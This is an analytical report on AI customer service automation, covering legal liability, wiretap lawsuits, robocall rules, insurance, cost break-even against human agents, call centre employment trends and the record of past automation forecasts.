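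Losing customers can cost more than paying claims. If 5% of the shop's misinformed customers leave, and each would have brought in $300 of profit, the loss is 45 cents per contact, 15 times the shop's expected liability. Cursor's loss of subscribers was a cost of this kind.

The averages hide the risk that a bot will repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anybody notices. Suppose an airline's bot gives 20,000 customers the wrong refund deadline and each loses $650. If 2% of them claim, the airline pays $260,000. If a few customers instead bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected and win full compensation, the airline pays $13 million, which is what it saves on 2.6 million contacts. Chat also leaves customers with written proof. Moffatt had a screenshot, whereas someone given the same advice by phone would probably have had to ask the company for its recording.

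### AI that listens to calls

American companies face a separate risk from software that records or analyses calls. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law older than the modern call centre, prohibits eavesdropping on a call without the consent of everyone on it. People can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any harm, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). At that rate, paying claims on 1,000 calls would cancel out a saving of $5 on each of a million contacts.

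A company that answers a call is a party to it, so it can hardly be accused of eavesdropping. Claimants therefore argue that the firm supplying the AI is a third party listening in. The supplier responds that it is merely the company's tool, like a tape recorder. California judges have disagreed about what makes a supplier a third party. Some consider whether it uses the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, while others consider only whether it could.

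Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to the phone company Verizon, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. This product can talk to callers itself or help human agents during a call, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). In June 2024, a judge dismissed the first version of *Ambriz v. Google* on the ground that Google had acted as the agent of a telephone company (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). The judge allowed Ambriz to amend the complaint.

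In February 2025 the judge let a new version of the suit against Google proceed. Google said it did not train its models on the calls without its business customers' consent, but the judge held that it was enough to allege that Google was able to do so, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The judge decided only whether the suit could continue.

The case was unresolved at the last report. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had all told callers that outside suppliers would record and assist with their calls. Google said it strictly requires its customers to give such notices, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing over the motion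 on 10 September.

Other claimants have had mixed results:

| Case | What the system did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Recorded and analysed calls to AT&T | A judge let it proceed in November 2025. |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Took phone orders for restaurants | A judge let it proceed. ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026. |
| *Galanter v. Cresta* | Analysed customer service calls | The parties settled before any ruling. |
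| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics | A judge dismissed it in January 2026. |
| *Guerra v. Papa John's* | Handled restaurant calls through a contractor's human agents | The companies won in June 2026. |

The judge in the Invoca case found it plausible that the firm was using calls for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). ConverseNow's exposure was potentially very large because its system handled millions of conversations a month for more than a thousand restaurants, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's account of the complaint. That case was settled, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), as was the Cresta case, according to lawsnap's *Is Your AI Phone System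 Wiretapping Your Customers?*

The claimant in the Heartland case sued under federal law, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. RingCentral, the phone supplier, sold an AI-powered service, so the judge considered listening to and analysing calls part of that service. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the judge also rejected the argument that the tool served separate purposes, because using calls to refine the AI was at least incidental to providing the service. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect more claimants to use state laws like California's as a result.

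In the Papa John's case, the judge held that one section of the California law covers landline, cordless and cellular phones but not computers that take calls over the internet. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) takes this as a sign that the litigation is turning in defendants' favour. The firm advises defendants, and it still recommends a notice at the start of the call that callers can't skip. The ruling doesn't affect the sections that the claimants against Google and Invoca rely on.

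A notice is an easy precaution, and many callers already hear one. Farley and Saladrigas warn that "this call may be recorded" may not cover live analysis by another firm, so some companies will need to rewrite theirs. These lawsuits target tools that help human agents as well as those that replace them, so a company that keeps its human agents but gives them AI assistants still faces the risk. A more accurate model won't reduce it.

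### Automated outbound calls

In February 2024 the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which has long restricted robocalls. Companies therefore need people's prior consent to call them with an AI voice, and for telemarketing that consent must be in writing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). They must also identify themselves and let people opt out of sales calls, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains, although there are exemptions, including one for emergencies.

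The penalties are $500 to $1,500 per call with no overall limit, according to 365agents' *TCPA, CCPA, and AI*, a guide from a seller of AI phone agents. A campaign of 100,000 calls without consent could cost $50 million to $150 million. In September 2024 the regulator proposed requiring AI callers to disclose that they are AI, and CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, another vendor's guide, described the proposal as unsettled in 2026. A rule that would make one opt-out apply to all of a company's automated calls will not take effect before 31 January 2027, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

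These limits matter a great deal to companies that use machines to sell or collect debts, as the Chinese lender in Choi and colleagues' experiment did. Call centres that mostly take incoming calls are much less affected, because the law restricts who may start a call with an artificial voice. A bot that rings a customer back is an awkward case, so a company that wants to use one should ask for consent when it offers the callback.

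### Insurance and contracts with vendors

Companies usually insure against rare large losses, but some insurers want to stop covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and, in two of the forms, "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, though nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt them.

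A customer who pays too much for a flight has not suffered any of these injuries, so the forms would make little difference to a claim like Moffatt's. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services, is more relevant. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. It removes cover for content or communications that a company creates with AI, and for breaches of legal duties in using AI.

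The exclusions may also favour older bots. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system trained on data and able to create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A bot that only recites prepared scripts probably falls outside that definition, so a company that replaces one with an LLM support agent could lose some of its cover.

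Other insurers sell cover for chatbot errors. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers a policy underwritten by several insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal fees when a chatbot performs much worse than expected. CX Today's *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* gives the example of a bot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, which triples its wrong answers. A bot that has always given the same wrong advice about one fare might not qualify, because its accuracy would not have dropped. Armilla has since introduced a broader policy that covers other people's financial losses from a model's invented or inaccurate answers, according to FF News.

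A company can also try to make its vendor pay. The CMA holds that a business answers to its customers even if somebody else built the bot, so a contract can only decide which of the two firms ultimately bears the cost. Cripps, a British law firm, advises businesses to test systems before they buy and to negotiate contractual protection. Vendors have good reason to refuse unlimited liability, because at $1 a contact, one $5,000 claim uses up the revenue from 5,000 contacts. Google requires its customers to notify callers, which makes the companies that use its software responsible for consent.

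### How companies limit the risk, and whether it slows them down

Companies have mostly responded by restricting what their bots do. DPD switched off the part that malfunctioned. Alibaba gave its system only standard problems, and Klarna's assistant mostly repeated the company's own documents. These restrictions also improve service, so they are not clear evidence that companies fear lawsuits.

A company can use fixed answers for questions about refunds, deadlines and cancellation rights. The model works out what the customer is asking, and the software displays wording the company has approved. The bot can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't invent a rule as Cursor's did. If the website and the bot draw on a single copy of the policy, they also can't contradict each other as Air Canada's did. However, customers with unusual cases get a standard paragraph and may still have to ask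 for a person.

There is little direct evidence that liability delays automation. An interviewee told GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, that insurance for AI tends to "unfreeze" legal and compliance teams that have been holding AI back. Such teams probably exist in many companies, but the remark comes from an article about a new insurance product, and sellers of insurance benefit when buyers think the risk is serious.

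In ContactBabel's 2011 survey, British insurers automated far fewer of their calls than finance firms did, which is consistent with liability slightly slowing automation in risky industries. Both had plenty to lose from bad advice, but banks get many low-risk requests for balances, while an insurer's customers are more likely to ask whether their policy covers something. Coverage questions are also harder to answer, so the low figure for insurers may have little to do with liability.

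The timing of later deployments counts against a large effect. Thirteen days after the *Moffatt* decision, Klarna announced that its assistant was handling two-thirds of its chats, and Salesforce later put its own system on its help site. AI-related lawsuits have grown quickly since, but few seem to concern wrong answers to customers. The total rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a count by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. The largest categories were patents (11.9%), copyright (11.2%) and personal injury (10.2%), which in this count meant mainly privacy violations and misuse of personal data.

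Insurance could change this, because a company that can tolerate a small average loss may not want to risk a very large one without cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most kinds of policy. She also thinks some will either leave exclusions out, because they make policies harder to sell, or cover AI for a higher premium. With a higher premium, a careful company would pay a little more for each automated contact, and companies that handle fraud reports or medical questions would pay the most.

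## Wages, prices and employment in call centres

A higher insurance premium might add a few cents to the cost of each automated contact, which matters more if the machine was only slightly cheaper than a person. The fourth explanation for the slow pace of automation is that human labour is often too cheap to be worth replacing. At current prices, this is a good explanation for short calls answered in the Philippines but a poor one for most calls answered in the United States.

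### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine answers first and passes on whatever it can't resolve. Let a be the cost of one attempt, r the share of contacts the machine resolves, and h the cost of having a human agent handle a contact. The company pays for every attempt, and then for a person whenever the attempt fails, so the average contact costs a + (1 − r)h. Without the machine it costs h. The machine therefore saves money only if:

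a < r × h

An attempt that costs 40 cents and resolves 30% of contacts pays off only if a human agent costs more than $1.33 per contact.

Many vendors now charge only for resolutions. Under this pricing, a bot saves money if each resolution costs less than having a person handle the contact, regardless of the share of contacts the bot resolves. The company saves less with a weak bot than with a good one, but it doesn't pay for the failures.

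The human agent costs in the table are estimates based on hourly pay. The median American customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The midpoint of the monthly pay range that Rogelberg quotes for the Philippines is $6.85 an hour, assuming a 160-hour month. The estimates assume that agents spend 65% of their paid time on contacts. They also assume that labour makes up 70% of costs in the United States, the share Holman and colleagues found in richer countries, and 50% in the Philippines. The 50% is a guess, based on the reasoning that low wages don't make software and phone lines cheaper.

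| | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per hour | $21.53 | $6.85 |
| Full cost per paid hour | $30.76 | $13.70 |
| Cost of a 190-second call | $2.50 | $1.11 |
| Cost of a ten-minute call | $7.89 | $3.51 |
| Most that an attempt can cost on a 190-second call, if half succeed | $1.25 | $0.56 |

The American figures may be too low for today's calls, since ContactBabel's average of £6.26 for a British call in 2022 is much closer to the ten-minute row. The Philippine figures may be too high, since more agents probably earn near the bottom of the pay range than near the top. At the lowest wage, a 190-second call costs about 25 cents.

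The rule also holds only if a failed attempt adds no cost beyond its price. In the Alibaba trial, chats that the system could not handle took 19% longer than they would have if a human agent had answered from the start. If that happened with every failure and the machine resolved half of contacts, a company could pay at most 81% of h per resolution, or about $2.02 in the United States and 90 cents in the Philippines.

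### What vendors charge

| Price per resolution | Shortest call worth automating, US agent | Shortest call worth automating, Philippine agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (HubSpot) | 38 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| $0.99 (Intercom) | 1.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| $1.50 (Zendesk, according to a competitor) | 1.9 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| $3.00 (Gartner's forecast for 2030) | 3.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

These times use the same assumptions as the first table but leave out the penalty for failed attempts. The three current prices are mainly for text. A human agent who handles two chats at once costs about half as much per minute of chat, so the times roughly double for chats. Intercom negotiates its voice price separately.

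At 99 cents a call, automating a typical 190-second call saves about $1.50 in the United States and 12 cents in the Philippines. Calls take longer after a failed attempt at automation, and including that extra time turns the Philippine saving into a loss of about 9 cents. An American company that has moved its calls to Manila gains very little from automating short calls, though it could still save about $2.50 on each ten-minute call the machine resolves.

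List prices have moved in different directions, but the price of Intercom's Fin has stayed at 99 cents. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* reports that when Fin launched in 2023, Intercom charged only if a customer confirmed that the answer had solved the problem. Intercom now charges whenever the customer asks for no further help, and also when Fin completes a set procedure that ends in a handover to a human agent. The company using Fin then pays both Intercom and the human agent, so the price of a solved problem may have risen.

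In April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, switched from charging $1 per conversation to charging 50 cents per resolved conversation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HubSpot says its system resolves about 65% of conversations. If so, the old price was equivalent to about $1.54 per resolution, and the new price is about two-thirds lower.

Zendesk is moving to price tiers that also count requests its software only partly automated, and it tells customers to ask its sales staff for prices. The $1.50 in the table comes from Goel (2026), who runs a rival company and has an interest in making Zendesk look expensive.

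The vendor's fee doesn't cover the staff who maintain the system. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, lists the software that coordinates the model with other systems, the controls on what it may do, and the tools for searching company documents. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year (an invented figure) on staff to maintain these, and the system resolves half of all contacts, at a fee of 99 cents per resolution. Each resolution then costs $4.99 in total at 100,000 contacts a year, and $1.39 at a million. If calls last 190 seconds, the company would need about 265,000 contacts a year to break even against American agents, and more than 3 million against Philippine ones.

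Fixed costs also favoured large centres in the speech recognition era. Companies automated few calls then, even though machines already cost far less per call than people. Fixed costs and the limits of the machines therefore explain that period better than the price of labour does.

### Gartner's $3 forecast

Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution, which is more than the cost of many offshore agents who serve consumers. To reach $3 in four years, Intercom's price would have to rise by about 32% a year and HubSpot's by about 57%.

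Gartner gives three reasons: data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising growth and seek profit, and companies will give AI more complex requests, which use more computing and need expensive staff to set up. The second reason is plausible, because a vendor that sells below cost to win customers will eventually want to recover its losses. HubSpot's price cut could be a subsidy of this kind.

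Rising complexity is a weaker reason to expect companies to automate less, because harder requests also take human agents longer. If AI moves from balance enquiries at 50 cents to billing disputes at $3, the average price per resolution goes up. But a dispute that takes a person ten minutes costs $7.89 in the United States and $3.51 in the Philippines, so the company still saves money in both countries.

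The cost could fall for several reasons. Vendors compete on price, and HubSpot already charges half as much as Intercom. A company that pays per attempt also gets cheaper resolutions as the model improves. At 50 cents an attempt, a resolution costs $2 when a quarter of attempts succeed and $1 when half do. Maintenance costs are spread over more resolutions as use grows. Gartner concludes that full automation will be "prohibitively expensive" for most organisations, but even at $3 a resolution, automation would save money on American calls longer than about four minutes.

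### Job counts that seem to conflict

Call centre employment is falling worldwide but growing in the Philippines. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by Revelio Labs in October 2026, estimates that global headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio Labs is an American company that estimates workforces from sources such as online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall in headcount from a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

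Seventy quarters from the start of 2009 end in mid-2026, so the 5.3% built up over about two and a half years, or roughly 2.2% a year. Managers in Gartner's November 2026 survey attributed cuts at a similar pace to AI, about 3.5% over 18 months if organisations of every size count equally.

The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, counted about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and expects 1.96 million at the end of 2026, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). But in July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 goal from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the 2025 figure.

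IBPAP's total covers IT support, back-office processing and other exported services as well as call centres. Slok's figure of nearly 2 million Philippine "call center" jobs is this wider total, which could rise while the number of call centre jobs stayed the same. Everest Group, a research firm, estimated that contact centres alone employed about 890,000 people when the whole industry earned $27.1 billion a year. The industry earned about $40 billion in 2025.

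The analyst firm Cavell, whose estimate Sellers cites, put the number of human agents worldwide at 15.3 million in 2025. A 5.3% fall from that level would be more than 800,000 jobs. The whole Philippine industry grew by 4.4% in 2025, or about 80,000 workers, so it could easily keep growing while the world total shrank.

Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, as the cheap-labour explanation predicts. Some of those jobs must have gone to the Philippines and other cheaper countries. But moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total, so offshoring can explain a global fall only if agents abroad handle more calls each or are missing from Revelio's data. People in poorer countries may be less likely to have an online profile, which would make some moves look like losses.

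Workforce growth in the Philippine industry is also slowing, from 8.2% in 2023 to an expected 3.6% in 2026, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. Jack Madrid, president of the industry association IBPAP, attributed its lower targets to AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries.

IBPAP cut its revenue goal for 2028 as well, from $59 billion to between $43.3 and $50.5 billion. The old plan implied $23,600 of revenue per worker, and the new one implies $23,400 to $23,600. The industry therefore expects to win less business than it had planned, and doesn't expect each worker to bring in more than the 2022 plan assumed. Automation by foreign clients would produce this pattern, because a call that an American company's bot resolves never reaches the Philippines, but so would competition from other countries.

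#### The United States

| Customer service representatives | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' count | 2,859,000 | | |
| Starting point for ten-year projections | | 2,814,000 | 2,666,000 |
| Full-time employees, from a household survey | 2,157,000 | 1,936,000 | 1,928,000 |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and the third from *Employed full time* (2026), a FRED data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. All three rows cover everyone with this job title, including people at shop counters and in bank branches, not just call centre agents.

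The most striking change is in the middle row. The bureau previously projected that the occupation would lose 153,700 jobs between 2024 and 2034, falling to 2,660,300, according to *Customer Service Representatives*, a page on the careers site Trade Colleges. The 2025 count was already within 6,000 of that total. The bureau now expects a further fall of 141,800, or 5%, by 2035, which is nearly the same decline as before from a starting point about 5% lower. WDGC, a consultancy that advises companies on where to put call centres, expects a fall closer to 10%, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

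One-year comparisons of these counts are rough because the bureau pools three years of employer surveys for each estimate. The household survey puts the drop earlier, with full-time jobs falling by 10% in 2024 and hardly changing in 2025. One would expect the opposite if better models were driving the losses. Full-time jobs had also risen by 16% between 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 they remained above their 2021 level. Some of the 2024 fall therefore looks like companies undoing a hiring boom.

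### Shrinking without layoffs

None of these declines required mass dismissals, since a call centre can shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover in American call centres at 30% to 45%, and estimates that employers need more than 750,000 replacements a year. Even at the 20% turnover Holman and colleagues found internationally, employers could have produced the whole fall that Revelio measured by leaving about one vacancy in nine unfilled.

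A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave pays no severance and attracts little attention. The cuts slow as other jobs become scarce, because fewer people quit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives over the coming decade, all of them to replace people who leave the occupation.

Philippine law also lets employers put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. According to Nearshore Americas, former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allege that it did this to at least 1,500 call centre staff. They say they lost their jobs after Verizon ended its contract. Employee counts based on company records could include such workers for months after their last call.

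Outsourcing contracts affect who gains from automation. A supplier that bills by the hour loses revenue with every call it automates. Nearshore Americas reports that clients increasingly pay for results instead, which lets the supplier keep part of the saving. TP, one of the largest call centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio.

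#### Young workers

When companies stop hiring, people looking for a first job lose most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

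*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that employment of young customer service representatives fell after 2022, while employment of older ones held steady or grew. In the occupations exposed to AI, including customer service, this gap came from reduced hiring of young workers, who did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before.

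The age pattern does not show that AI is better at young people's work than at older people's. Call centres recruit many people with little experience, so a centre that replaces fewer leavers will employ fewer 23-year-olds, whatever its reason for doing so. The earlier study of a tool that suggested replies to agents at a software company even found that the newest agents gained most from AI, which might have made them more worth hiring.

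### What AI did not necessarily cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they don't estimate what AI caused. For the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 when they also control for interest rates and remote work. That last estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also started to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

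The weak market for graduates explains less about call centres than about software, because representatives typically need only a high school diploma. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree.

Other causes began before AI could have had much effect. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two papers cited in the SIEPR brief found that hiring in exposed occupations turned down between those two events. Companies had also over-hired during the pandemic. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, Goldman Sachs dates the slower growth of job openings in exposed industries to the second half of 2022, which is too early for LLM support agents to be a plausible cause. Goldman's researchers list call centres among the industries furthest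 below their past employment trend, as City AM's *Goldman* reports.

Global headcount in Revelio's data began to fall before AI models could reliably handle customer requests. It peaked in December 2023, and in June 2024 the best models still failed more than half of the simulated requests in τ-bench. Managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, which would fit the premature cuts that Gartner analysts describe, but websites and scripted bots were also taking over work at the time.

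Later data strengthen the case that AI contributed to the decline. The gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. According to Revelio, call centre employment in middle-income countries followed other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American customer service postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above theirs. A general slump would have hit other office work too. AI therefore probably explains a growing part of the decline since 2024, but these sources can't show how much.

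### Whether cheaper service raises demand

Slok uses rising Philippine employment to argue for a Jevons effect, in which companies buy more calls as calls get cheaper. Counts of customer contacts would be a much better test, but companies rarely publish them.

Employment data still set some limits. If global headcount is a fair measure of total human work, that work has fallen by 5.3%, and the change in contacts depends on how much human time each one now takes:

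| Fall in human time per contact | Implied change in contacts |
|---|---|
| None | −5% |
| 10% | +5% |
| 20% | +18% |

Contacts may therefore have grown, perhaps by a lot if AI has saved a lot of time. But Slok's claim requires them to have grown fast enough to keep the same number of people busy, and worldwide they haven't. In the Philippines, revenue and job growth have slowed since 2023. If cheaper service were creating a boom there, job growth should have sped up as AI improved.

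Slok also points out that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and the industry's 1.9 million workers are only about 4% of the labour force, so if one in twenty of them lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

AI could also help offshore centres without increasing demand. Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggest that AI makes labour easier to trade across languages. An early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. An agent in Manila who can answer Spanish or Japanese customers through a translator may take work from agents in Spain or Japan.

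Low wages do not seem to be keeping Philippine companies from using AI. About two-thirds of the country's digital services exporters use it, and only a quarter have seen a shift in jobs, according to a World Bank report covered by the Manila Bulletin (2025). This fits Slok's view better than the idea that cheap labour keeps AI out. But using AI can mean giving agents a tool that drafts replies. The break-even rule gives no reason to avoid such a tool, because it costs little and the company keeps the agent. Intercom's tool costs $35 a month per user, or about 3% of a Philippine agent's pay at the midpoint of the range.

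Cavell expects the number of human agents worldwide to rise to 16.8 million by 2029, and estimates that it would have risen by another 1.9 million without automation. This implies that demand for agents' work would have grown by about 5% a year without automation. The forecast also requires headcount to start growing soon, after two years of decline. Gartner predicts that new rules will raise the volume of contacts handled by people by 30% by 2028, because more customers will use their right to refuse the cheaper automated service.

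## Forecasting how fast more capable systems will spread

Cavell expects the number of human agents to keep growing until 2029, while Forrester thinks half of all call centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but vendors, analysts and executives have been predicting the pace of call centre automation for more than twenty years, and many of their deadlines have passed.

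### What centres planned and what they did

*Voice recognition* (2002), a news item in the journal Work Study, reports a forecast by Mike Cleugh of Dimension Data, an IT services company that sold call centre technology. Cleugh said that 28% of centres already used "voice technology" and 47% planned to, so three-quarters would be using it within a year. He predicted that it would have "decimated" call centres within five years, but admitted that he had been following it for ten years and that "it has always been promised".

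Dimension Data's own surveys are the best check on Cleugh. Insurance Times reported on one in which 6% of centres used speech recognition. That survey almost certainly dates from 2003, because it covered more than 200 centres and made comparisons with 1999. ITWeb's *Findings from the Merchants Global Contact Centre Benchmarking Report 2003* (2003) describes a survey in the same series that was the same size and also made comparisons with four years earlier. Cleugh's "voice technology" must have covered much more than speech recognition, since use can hardly have dropped from 28% to 6% in a year.

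| Dimension Data survey | Centres using speech recognition | Centres with plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, over 200 centres | 6% | 44% planned to upgrade their phone menus or add speech within two years |
| About 2005 | 6% | 17% planned to add speech within 12 months |
| 2007, 403 centres | 13.5% | 24.7% planned to add speech |

The middle row comes from the Dutch magazine Computable, and the last from Kobie's *Speech recognition creeping into call centres*. The table omits the 2006 survey because accounts of it conflict. ITWeb reported that 31% used speech recognition, while Singh (2006) gave the same figure for phone menus. If ITWeb was right, use of speech recognition more than halved the following year.

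The 44% is a poor guide to speech recognition because it includes centres that only wanted a better touch-tone menu. The plans from about 2005 are easier to compare with what happened. If every centre had carried them out, use of speech recognition would have reached 23% in a year. It reached 13.5% in about two years, so centres achieved a little under half of the planned increase in about twice the time. Each survey asked different centres, so this is only a rough estimate of how much to discount such plans.

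Cleugh reached his three-quarters figure by adding the share who planned to buy to the share who already had. A co-author of the 2006 survey added the same two shares (31% plus 17%) and expected "almost a half" within a year. This method assumes that every planned purchase goes ahead on time.

The same kind of figure is in circulation now. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders, Gartner found that 31% had laid off human agents because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. When Gartner surveyed leaders in October 2025, 20% had reduced staffing because of AI. The next survey, which found 21%, took place in July and August 2026, according to *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*, a French report on it. More than half of the planning period had gone by, and the share had risen by one point out of a possible eleven. (The 31% counts only layoffs, while the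 other two figures may include jobs that companies left unfilled.)

### Older forecasts that have come due

Gartner's most quoted forecast was that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their dealings with companies without a human. The blogger Craig Bailey traced it to a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011. Gartner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 customers and found that only 13% had solved their problem entirely through self-service.

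The two figures measure different things. People quoted the forecast as one about customer service, and by that measure it failed badly. It may have come true on a generous count, since someone who checks a banking app 50 times a year and phones once has handled 98% of those interactions without a human.

Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of customer service interactions had needed a human agent in 2014, and predicted that the share would fall to a third by 2017, a drop of about 27 percentage points in two or three years. The slower decline over the previous decade gave reason to doubt this. Finextra's *Benchmarking call centres, CRM and Self-Service*, a blog post on a later Dimension Data survey, reports that the share of transactions needing an agent had taken ten years to fall from 90% to 69%. In Britain, live phone calls still made up 63% of the contacts that reached call centres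 in 2022, according to ContactBabel's *UK Contact Centres* (2025), though that count leaves out problems people solved on websites.

ITPro reported that Gartner expected 25% of customer service operations to use chatbots by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. In Britain, 34% used them by 2022, so the forecast was about right or a little early. But the bots completed only about 1% of British customer contacts that year.

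Steve Morrell of ContactBabel made the opposite mistake in 2009, when he thought touch-tone menus had "probably peaked". Robinson reports that the share of British centres using either touch-tone or speech had fallen from 67% in 2007 to 64%. A survey of 210 managers has a margin of error of about six points, so the share may not have fallen. By 2012 touch-tone use had risen from 56% to 68%.

| Forecast | Due | Nearest outcome | Result |
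|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of centres use voice technology (Cleugh, 2002) | 2003 | 6% used speech recognition in 2003 | Far too high |
| Speech recognition reaches 23% of centres (managers' plans, about 2005) | About 2006 | 13.5% in 2007 | Too high |
| Touch-tone menus have peaked (Morrell, 2009) | None given | Use rose by 12 points in three years | Wrong direction |
| 85% of dealings need no human (Gartner, 2011) | 2020 | 13% of customers solved their problem in self-service | Far too high for customer service |
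| A third of interactions need a human (Gartner, 2015) | 2017 | Live calls were 63% of British contacts in 2022 | Too fast |
| 25% of service operations use chatbots (Gartner, 2018) | 2020 | 34% of British centres in 2022 | About right |

Gartner (2022) also predicted that by 2026 AI would automate one in ten agent interactions, up from 1.6%, and cut agents' labour costs by $80 billion. There is no worldwide count to check the first forecast against. The savings forecast looks too high. Gartner counted 17 million agents, so if automating a tenth of their work saves $80 billion, the average agent must cost about $47,000 a year. That is more than the median American representative's pay and several times a typical Philippine agent's. Gartner also expected savings from calls that AI handled in part, which could explain some of the difference.

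Gartner has twice raised its forecast for the share of customer service contacts that will come from "machine customers", devices and programs that contact a company on their owner's behalf, and each time it has set a later date. In 2015 it expected connected devices to start 5% of service cases by 2018. Gartner (2023) expected machine customers to account for 20% of incoming contacts by 2026. It also expected them to make 100 million requests by 2024, only slightly more than the 94 million calls the US Social Security helpline receives each year. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) puts the share at half of all service requests by 2030.

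Most of these forecasters sold the technology or advice about it, so they had a reason to predict fast change. Service leaders, who would have to make the cuts, were more cautious. In 2024 most of them told Gartner they expected generative AI to reduce headcount by 5% or less (Mitchell, 2025, *Totally, Totally Gone*). The cuts Gartner measured in 2026 averaged about 3.5% over 18 months across the whole group, with organisations of every size weighted equally.

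Some forecasts have underestimated what the technology can do. Voice systems, for example, have improved much faster than Goehler of Zendesk expected.

### Altman's prediction

Mitchell's title comes from Sam Altman, who told the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone", giving customer support as an example. By September he had retreated considerably, saying only that he was confident "a lot of" the people who do support by phone or computer would lose their jobs, as Roche (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*.

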